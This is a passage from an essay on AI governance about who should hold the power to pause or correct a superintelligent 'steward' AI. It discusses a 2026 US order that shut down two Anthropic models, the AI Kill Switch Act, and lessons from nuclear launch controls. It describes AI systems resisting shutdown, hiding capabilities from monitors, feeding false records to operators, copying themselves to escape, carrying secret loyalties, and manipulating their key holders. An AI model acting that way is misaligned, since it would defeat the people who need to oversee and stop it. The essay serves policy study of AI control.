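None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a model. Transluce comes closest, because it can take concerns directly to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and will give the committee its full findings. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for agencies that can issue binding orders to a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the labs. The terms Anthropic announced a month later do not remove the first problem. Evaluators like these would be more valuable if they reported to an outside key holder who could act on their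 findings.

### How insiders could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a worse possibility than a lab failing to stop its system, that a few people in control of advanced AI use it to take over a country. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do their work would remove this check.

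A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems that obey him alone. Insiders at a lab could also build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, and those systems might pass the loyalties on to successors they help design. Even without secret loyalties, executives with exclusive access to the best models could put the equivalent of an enormous expert staff to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy before outsiders knew these abilities existed.

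Plotters might need only one secret correction to a steward, because it would already be running essential services.

In the OpenAI crisis, the staff defeated the board because they could walk out, and they could equally have defeated a chief executive who had ordered something monstrous. They had this power because OpenAI needed its researchers. A lab whose AI did most of the research would need them less, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. The informal check that employees provide could therefore be weakest at the lab that builds a steward.

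Davidson and his colleagues propose several remedies. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks, and audit them for secret loyalties. Developers should also secure the models against company staff, share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and tell outsiders what their systems can do and how the company uses them. Governments should avoid depending on one supplier for military AI and require the systems they buy to obey the law rather than any one officeholder.

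Anthropic has adopted part of this program. In its constitution, it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, including Anthropic, on the similar reasoning that such attempts have always needed many people's help. But the constitution covers general-access models, and labs also keep versions with fewer limits. OpenAI, for instance, has given outside biology experts a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, even a harmful one. Such models are useful for measuring dangerous abilities, but they would not refuse an insider who misused them.

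### One person with one veto

Another way to limit insiders is to give them a power too narrow to be worth seizing. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on a superintelligence that would act on humanity's idealized wishes included a "Last Judge", one person who would look at what the AI was about to do. The judge could veto the plan once, before it took effect, but could not rewrite it.

Yudkowsky kept the role narrow because he did not want the builders to hijack humanity's future. A judge who could amend the plan, or keep rejecting plans until a suitable one appeared, would in effect be choosing that future. He also wanted to give people as little reason as possible to fight over who controlled the project, and a single veto gives them less to fight over than the power to give orders.

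The design limits what a bad judge can do, but a bribed or frightened judge could still reject an excellent plan or approve a terrible one, and nobody could stop the terrible plan once it was approved. The veto also comes before the AI acts, whereas people would need to supervise a steward for as long as it governed. Renewing the veto every year would create a permanent official whom every government would want to control.

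Even so, Yudkowsky's reasoning supports separating the power to pause from the power to correct. Executives who could only pause the steward could not redirect it to serve themselves. They could still do great harm, because a company able to black out 60 countries could demand major concessions from their governments.

### Every other holder needs the staff

A lab's defenders can reply that taking the override away from the lab would change less than people hope. A government can order a pause, but someone has to carry it out, and in June 2026 the US government's order about foreign users of Anthropic's models went to Anthropic. If a council of states held the override, it would still depend on logs collected by the lab's employees and on their word that the system had no backdoor.

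The events of 2023 give this reply some force, since any outside key holder whom the staff refused to obey might end up like OpenAI's board. But staff do not gain the right to decide just because their skills are needed. With an outside key holder, staff who disagreed with a decision would have to defy it openly, whereas a lab with sole authority could decide as it liked.

How much an outside holder needs the lab's staff also depends on the kind of override. The owner of a data center can cut its power without understanding the model, and Nitzberg's keep-alive scheme would not need the lab's engineers either. Correction is far harder to do without the lab, because somebody has to retrain the steward and judge whether the retraining worked. Nearly everyone able to do that would probably work for the lab, and correction is also the power a plotter would most want. The lab is therefore a much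 better candidate to order a brief pause on its own authority than to change the steward's goals without outside consent.

Even this smaller role might not last. The Anthropic founders' special share lapses after five of the seven have gone. A steward could easily govern for longer than that. By then the people who built it may have retired, and their successors may rely on the steward to explain how it works.

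## One government: the US order of June 2026 and the AI Kill Switch Act

A national government is the obvious alternative to the laboratory. It outlasts a company's founders, and it has inspectors, courts and police to make a company obey. A recent example is the US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June

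Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to defend software against hackers.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department allowed 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models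 kept running.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a limited set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, significant computing power for research, and dedicated staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

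### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that they had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The government considered this serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

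Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it, and that the weaknesses it found were minor and already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the test because the other models were publicly available. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Christakis, also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, since GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on how dangerous the flaw was.

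Officials may still have been right to act that Friday, because an emergency halt can be right before anyone knows the cause, as with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. But the Commerce Department's letter did not identify the flaw or state what would count as fixing it. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

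### An export rule used as a recall power

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

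Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but weak in places. The model's weights would be the clearest thing to control, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would therefore reach only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. The government could instead argue that the model's dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The law has also not traditionally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

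Christakis finds that the government had no clear, ready-to-use power to order the models shut off for everyone. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for making companies produce things. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. The export rules were available within hours, but they apply to foreigners.

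### What people abroad could do about it

Those affected could do very little. The US government did not consult allied governments, and Christakis faults it for not even notifying them. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because its teams in Canada had lost access, but the government lifted the controls within a week of the first reports of the suit. HSF Kramer advises businesses that depend on American models to review their contracts and prepare for a sudden loss of access.

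Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A spokesman for the European Commission took the episode as further evidence that Europe needed more technological independence. Some Europeans went further and argued that they were better off without the models. Christakis thinks this is bad advice for now, because European banks and hospitals could use the models to find their weaknesses before attackers do.

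Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the letter with a memorandum the White House had issued a week earlier, which directed its security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on. The government then made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments relied on.

Christakis, though he had criticized the order himself, argues that people should not read it as a weapon against Europe or any other ally. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users, including Americans, and seemed content when the company did so to comply with the order. The reference to foreigners came from the export rules, and a government that wanted to single out Europe would hardly have accepted Americans losing access too.

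This is a convincing account of the motive, but it explains the shutdown better than the reopening. American organizations got Mythos 5 back first, while partners in other countries had to wait for further talks. Christakis also agrees that one government's decision was enough to take the models away from everyone, and allies lose access in such a case even if the cause is a badly chosen legal tool.

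Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. During the shutdown it changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship data, presumably to comply with the order. If a steward managed power grids, it would be clear which country each grid served. If engineers made it possible to disconnect one country at a time, so that each people could decide for itself, the US government could also cut off other countries and keep the steward running at home. American voters would then have much less reason to object.

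### One office, one mistake

The order worked very quickly. The letter arrived three days after the models' release, and both models were off that same night. A council of states could not easily match that speed. The government could act this fast because it did not have to persuade anyone else. Presidential control of nuclear weapons is fast for much the same reason.

Relying on one decision-maker also leaves no protection against its errors. A single holder who was right eight times in ten would fail to order a needed override 20 percent of the time and would order a wrongful one just as often. With ten such holders, and five votes required for an override, those rates would be 0.6 and 3.3 percent.

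A single office is also easier to capture, because anyone who wants to force or prevent an override has only one target. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, but there were grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the two were in court over the blacklisting. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks maintained, it is hard to see why those models should have been exempt.

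The order's legitimacy was poor even for Americans, who could not read the reasons for it. It was worse for foreigners, who could not vote for the officials who issued it, even though the order explicitly applied to them and the all-affected principle gave them a claim to a say.

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress must set standards and a procedure if the government is going to treat these models as assets it can turn on and off.

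### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a procedure in July. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that they announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; US House of Representatives, 2026) would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

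The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
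- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so officials could act before a disaster. That is a strength for anything like a steward, which might do no visible damage until it was too late to stop. But the fourth kind is very broad. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, a secretary could have argued that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The exception for testing, on the other hand, could exclude too much. OpenAI's rogue agent escaped during a test, so the company could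 argue that the incident that prompted the bill would not have counted.

The response must be proportionate to the incident. The secretary can order a company to suspend particular accounts, end all access or shut the system down. When writing the technical rules, the secretary must also consider gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling a capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last step would matter most to a country whose grid the steward ran, and it would work only if someone had maintained the backup.

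After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance by an audit, an inspection or other technical means. Because the weights survive, even a full shutdown under the bill is legally closer to a pause than to dissolution, which is sensible for an emergency power. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a pause could last indefinitely.

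### Who can object, and who cannot

The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and the law treats silence as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

These rules favor stopping over continuing, which is reasonable for a few days. But the secretary is the first to review their own decision, and can let it stand by doing nothing. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order might well end before any judge ruled on it.

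A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum fine, a firm that just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A richer lab could defy an order for longer, but the secretary can also refer the case to the attorney general, who can take the company to court.

Only the company can petition or ask for review, so a hospital that runs on the system cannot, nor can a foreign government. No independent experts take part in the decision, and no judge has to approve an order in advance. Congress receives a report, but the bill gives it no deadline and no special power to end the order. Nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders may be unable to judge whether an order was justified. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions, this secrecy would count heavily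 against the bill.

The bill would require the secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States. The secretary would therefore have no duty under this provision to consider whether a pause threatened the power supply in Kenya.

Giving the other two officials a real vote would help a little. If any two of the three could issue an order, and each were independently right 80 percent of the time, both kinds of error would fall from 20 percent to about 10. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same president can fire all three.

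The bill might also not cover the steward. If a charity or treaty organization ran the steward without charge, the steward would earn no revenue, and the bill exempts systems whose use is purely non-commercial. The secretary can revise some of the definitions each year, but it would be better to settle whether the bill covers the steward before it takes office.

### A rival bill and a stalled Congress

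Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, instead wanted developers to decide when to use a kill switch, which his AI Emergency Button Act would require in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his objection that the mandate was open-ended and could reach search engines and medical software. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

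Paul was right that a broad mandate could cover harmless products, though H.R. 9917 largely avoids this with its thresholds for computing power and revenue. Kennedy's bill has a worse weakness in the case of a steward. It would guarantee that a switch existed but leave the laboratory to decide whether to use it, and it would do nothing about an executive who refused.

Neither bill had good prospects this autumn. In *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Kennedy told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for action on AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the negotiations saw only one viable AI safety bill before 2027, a separate one that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were drafting. If both chambers don't pass H.R. 9917 before the current Congress ends in early January,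 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The British government has rejected a kill switch of its own.

The public is more worried than this record suggests. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. But Klaassen and Frazier object that the kill switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified.

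H.R. 9917 is clear about who decides but much less clear about what the secretary may shut off, since an order can reach anything from one user's account to the whole system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, and a flaw in the safeguards of one led to the loss of both. With a steward, an order prompted by an error in one country's water system could similarly stop the grids in 60 countries. The bill lists the incidents that can justify a shutdown and requires the response to be proportionate to the incident. But a steward might commit a minor covered incident while keeping millions of people alive, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh the incident against the harm of stopping the system.

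CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* rejects mandatory switches entirely, arguing that they would endanger the infrastructure they are meant to protect. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor for the US government. The comparison has some force, because a switch that can stop a steward everywhere would be an excellent target for a hostile state, which could use it to black out its enemies without attacking their power stations. That is a reason to guard the switch heavily and perhaps to require several people to operate it, but having no switch would be worse if the steward itself became the danger.

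### When the order does not reach the machine

All of these proposals assume that once someone gives the order, the system will stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that if the US government had to stop an AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough.

They describe six responses, each blunter than the one before. People first have to notice the problem. They can then disconnect the system from networks and cancel its passwords, have the developer shut down the model, or have the data center's operator shut down the building. If those steps fail, the government can try to force internet companies to cut the site's connections. The last response is to cut the power, which may also fail because data centers have backup supplies. In two recent events,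 data centers kept running after losing their connection to the grid.

The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds false records to the firm running it. The original developer cannot turn the agent off because the license gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

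H.R. 9917 would handle this case badly. The bill might not cover the firm running the agent, which could earn far less than $500 million from it. The developer probably would meet that threshold, but an order to the developer would accomplish nothing. According to Colgan and colleagues, if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. The agent could copy itself elsewhere in the time that takes. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

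They also warn against treating the failures on the ladder as independent. A capable system could cause several at once by deceiving its operators, corrupting its own records or threatening the people who might shut it down. A steward would have even more opportunity to do this, because it would run the electricity grid that officials wanted to use against it. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. For a steward the two are connected, because a government that cannot enforce its order must rely on the laboratory's staff, who may refuse.

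### What a single national key means abroad

A state that prepared properly would still be a better holder of this authority than the laboratory in several ways. It can compel a company to act, send inspectors to check that it obeyed, and punish it if it lied. The outside evaluators now working inside the labs can do none of this. The state's own citizens can challenge the decision in court and vote the government out. A state is also well placed to order the first pause, at least when the computers are on its territory.

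People in other countries would get some of the benefit, because a dangerous steward threatens them too. But they would depend on Washington's decisions. A wrongful pause could cut off electricity in the 60 managed countries from the earlier example, and they would have no right of appeal. They also could not order a pause themselves if Washington refused one they needed. If the steward began rationing water unfairly in ten countries while serving American interests well, those countries could only ask the United States to act against its own advantage.

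Washington might influence other governments without ever using the key. A government that depended on the steward would think carefully before opposing the United States on trade or a military base, even if nobody had threatened it. The sensible response would be to keep human grid operators trained, which is expensive, or to build a rival steward, which could be dangerous. French politicians were already calling for more national AI after France lost access to two commercial models for less than three weeks.

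Congress could reduce these problems without giving up US authority over the steward. It could make every order expire after two weeks unless a wider group renewed it, require immediate notice to affected governments, and let them petition on the same terms as the company. It could also keep the power to pause separate from any power to rewrite the steward's goals. But a later Congress could repeal these protections by an ordinary vote, and the countries relying on them would have no say.

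## Nuclear weapons: two-person rules and coded locks

A government that gave one official the override would have to stop everyone else from using it and make sure it worked when the official gave the order. The United States has faced the same problem with nuclear weapons since 1945. A weapon must always fire when the president properly orders it, and never at any other time. According to War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, the political scientist Peter Feaver named this the *always/never dilemma*.

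The two goals conflict. In his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) gives the example of letting officers in the field decide to fire. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but a confused officer might start a war by mistake. Locks stop a rogue officer, but they also stop a loyal one whose code never arrives. Feaver thinks no balance stays right permanently, because enemies and technology change.

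### One person gives the order

In the United States, many people share the work of launching nuclear weapons, but the president alone decides whether to launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began partly as a check on the military. Knight-Boyle (2025) recounts in *All the King's Weapons*, a history of launch authority, that the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Japan. President Truman had little part in preparing it. He took control of any further use that August, and the National Security Council made presidential authority formal policy in 1948. In 1962 President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason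 for the president to have this decision, and that "history had given him this power." Whoever first holds the power to override a steward might likewise keep it only because they had it first.

To order a launch, the president proves his identity by reading a code from a card to a military command center. The center can send a coded message of about 150 characters to the launch crews within a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the message, and nobody can recall them. If enemy missiles were already on the way, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

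Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects those who doubt an order's legality to consult more often than refuse. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would ask for more information rather than say no. Even a question can be unwelcome from a lower-ranking officer. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online foreign policy magazine, reports that the Air Force relieved Major Harold Hering of his duties after he asked how he would know whether a launch order was legal.

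Sole authority also has a practical weakness, because an enemy might prevent any order by killing one person. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, discussed declassified studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could have killed America's leaders and cut their links to the forces. Blair (2014) also describes documents in which successive presidents granted conditional launch authority in advance. So in theory only the president could give the order, but others could have given it in an emergency. A steward's key holders would need substitutes too, and outsiders should know who the substitutes are.

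### Locks inside the weapons

Around 1960, a team inspecting American nuclear weapons in Europe found a plane on a runway with live bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and one of the inspectors, the physicist Harold Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

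Agnew and others promoted a better answer called the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that interrupts a weapon's arming circuits until somebody enters the right code. Some early versions were four-digit combination locks, so that two people could each know half the code. Later ones shut down after too many wrong guesses, and designers buried them so deep in the weapon that trying to bypass the lock would ruin the weapon.

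Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. His memorandum, NSAM-160, published as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covers every weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by American troops, but not missiles based in the United States. The armed forces resisted the locks at first, then accepted them partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse in a crisis. But when two NATO members fought in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Locking the rest took about two more years.

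Coded locks separated possession of a weapon from the ability to fire it, but they did so for Washington's benefit. A host country could no longer fire an American weapon without American consent, but it gained no power to stop the Americans from firing one from its soil. Countries that host a steward's data centers could be in the same position if someone else held all the keys to its override.

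### How launch crews vote

The Minuteman, America's land-based nuclear missile, has a more elaborate system. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five underground launch centers, each with a crew of two officers. According to the National Park Service, which preserves one of these centers, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys. When both officers turn their keys together, the crew casts one vote to launch. Votes from two crews launch the missiles immediately.

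Knight-Boyle notes that six officers could therefore refuse and the launch would still go ahead, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four officers could block it if each belonged to a different crew, because each crew needs both its members and only one full crew would be left. Even then, the launch might go ahead, since an aircraft can send the commands instead. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes the aircraft as a backup in case something had compromised every crew on the ground.

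A single crew's vote also counts, but only after a delay. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required a timer that held back a lone crew's launch command for at least 30 minutes on some missiles and six hours on others. Any crew that saw a launch command without having received a valid order had to cancel it immediately. If nobody canceled it, the missiles would launch when the timer expired. The delay helps with both halves of the always/never dilemma, because four other crews can cancel a rogue crew's command, while the last crew alive after an attack can still retaliate.

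A crew cannot use its power to cancel as a permanent veto. Wiese explains that several launch centers can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) describes a dangerous flaw that a committee of outside scientists and officials found in the Minuteman before it entered service. If one crew sent a launch command and another canceled it, the missiles stayed primed, and a single further command from a different center would fire them. By then the crews would be tense and expecting war. The committee wanted each cancellation to reset the missiles after a short delay, without letting any single officer block a launch forever.

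The committee also doubted that two people were enough when 50 missiles might be launched at once. It did not expect people in similar surroundings to fail independently, and noted that hijackings and attacks on police come in bursts.

Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an unauthorized launch. Both members of a given crew would then join with a probability of one in a million, and at least two of the five crews would do so with a probability of about one in 100 billion. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a forged order fools everybody, the forgery is 100,000 times more likely than the conspiracy, and adding more officers would not prevent it.

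### The code of eight zeros

These safeguards were weaker than they looked. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote about the missing locks on Minuteman missiles after asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, what he had believed about them at the time. Blair claimed that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's manuals. The edition in force in 1973 shows the panel with all eight dials at zero and instructs crews to keep them there under normal conditions. Its launch checklist includes turning the switch beside the dials but has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 edition adds such a step. A declassified official history also records that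 a program in 1977 removed the code from the launch centers, so that crews would have to receive it with the order to launch.

This is strong evidence for Blair's account. The phrase "under normal conditions" could allow for a different wartime code, but crews could hardly have entered one that their checklist never mentioned. Kennedy's memorandum had not required locks on these missiles, so setting the code to zeros did not violate it. But for about fifteen years, anyone who assumed that the panel's eight dials required a secret code would have been wrong.

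The change came from an Air Force plan to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let one officer in each crew nap. It needed a real lock to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Blair adds that officers had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, while their superiors ignored it.

Feaver calls this the "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find shortcuts, which their superiors may never discover. An override council could expect the same problem. If entering a code took an hour and the council practiced every week, someone would eventually write the code on a wall to save time.

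### Russia, Britain and the submarine B-59

Other nuclear states also let very few people make the decision, though outsiders know less about how they do it. Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have command briefcases like his, but it is unclear whether he needs either of them to agree. In Britain the prime minister alone can authorize a launch. Each missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. As far as the public record shows, the crew does not need a code from London to fire, and the main safeguard is that several people aboard must act together.

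The best-known story of a shared nuclear decision comes from a Soviet submarine, B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges around it to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by refusing when the other two wanted to.

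The evidence for this well-known story is limited. It rests largely on an account that Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, gave about forty years later. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Arkhipov and another officer then calmed him. The commander of another submarine on the same mission doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. In Arkhipov's own account, the greatest danger came later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired near it. It is also uncertain whether any rule required three officers to consent.

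Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole submarine group and was aboard B-59 by chance. If Orlov was right, the episode shows that a respected colleague who is present can stop a frightened commander. It is much weaker evidence for a formal veto.

### Why stopping a steward is different

Two-person rules are meant to make a destructive act difficult. If they work too well in peacetime, a missile stays in its silo and nobody suffers. But a steward that is starting to fail may do more harm every minute, and a rule that slows down the people trying to pause it would give it more time to do that harm.

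Suppose two key holders each judge correctly eight times in ten, independently. If both must agree, a needed override fails 36 percent of the time and a wrongful one succeeds 4 percent of the time. If either can act alone, a needed override fails only 4 percent of the time, but a wrongful one succeeds 36 percent of the time. Requiring agreement suits dissolution, where a mistake might be permanent. Letting either holder act alone suits an urgent pause, provided that others can soon end it, but an enemy who wanted to black out the 60 managed countries would then need to bribe or threaten only one person.

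Missile crews also have an easier question to answer, because they check whether the codes in the message match the codes in their safe. A steward's key holders would have to judge whether the steward was failing, and they could argue for weeks over evidence that the steward itself had supplied.

Unlike a warhead, a superintelligent steward could also argue with its guards. It could learn what each key holder feared and tailor its case to each, or show them all the same false evidence. The Air Force screens launch officers for signs of unreliability, but the screening assumes that most people pass and that the few who fail do so for unrelated reasons. A steward could make several reliable key holders unreliable at once.

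Guards who obeyed any order with a matching code and ignored all arguments would be hard for a steward to manipulate, but they would also carry out a foolish or illegal order, which was Hering's worry. Guards who stopped to think could refuse such an order, but the steward could try to persuade them. The best answer is probably to have a council weigh the evidence and decide, while operators who have no contact with the steward only check that the order is authentic and then carry it out. This would protect the operators from persuasion, but the council would still need protection from it.

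Another feature of the locks would be dangerous to copy. They make a modern nuclear weapon useless if somebody tampers with it, which is nearly always the safer outcome. But a steward that shut down whenever it detected tampering could leave hospitals without power.

### What an override council could copy

The nuclear rules on who may hold which codes would transfer well to a superintelligent steward. U.S. Air Force rules barred any one person from having all the information needed to launch a weapon. Someone who had seen certain code data for a missile site could not enter that site until the computers had completed a check. Similarly, the engineers who maintained a steward's off switch should not hold keys to it, and key holders should not have access to the machinery. A later section covers mathematical ways to split a single key.

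The 1961 committee considered stationing people beside every silo with a switch that could cut power to the missile's igniter. It dropped the idea partly because this would have doubled the missile's operating costs over five years. Instead, it chose a separate set of enabling switches in the launch centers, though it admitted that the long cables between the switches and the silos were a weakness. Stationing people at each of a steward's data centers with a breaker they could pull by hand would also be expensive, but the steward could not block them by corrupting the network, and the cost would be small compared with that of running 60 countries' power grids.

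Authentication would matter even more for correcting a steward than for launching a missile. Launch crews compare an order with codes they already have in a locked safe, so a convincing voice is not enough. A steward that managed telecommunications could imitate every member of the council on a video call, so operators would need codes that had never passed through its systems. They would also need spares in case codes were lost. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his identification card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 attempt to kill him.

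Codes and switches are of little use if nobody has practiced with them. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the US simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, though the performance data are secret. A steward's council should publish its test results where it safely can, because countries without a key would otherwise have to trust the council's claim that the switch worked.

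Drills carry their own risks. The U.S. Air Force committee observed that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. The 1996 rules therefore required crews to put an indefinite delay on every missile outside the test before starting it. A council could likewise practice by disconnecting the steward from one district at a time, with human operators ready to take over, while blocking any command to the other districts. These drills would also keep the operators trained.

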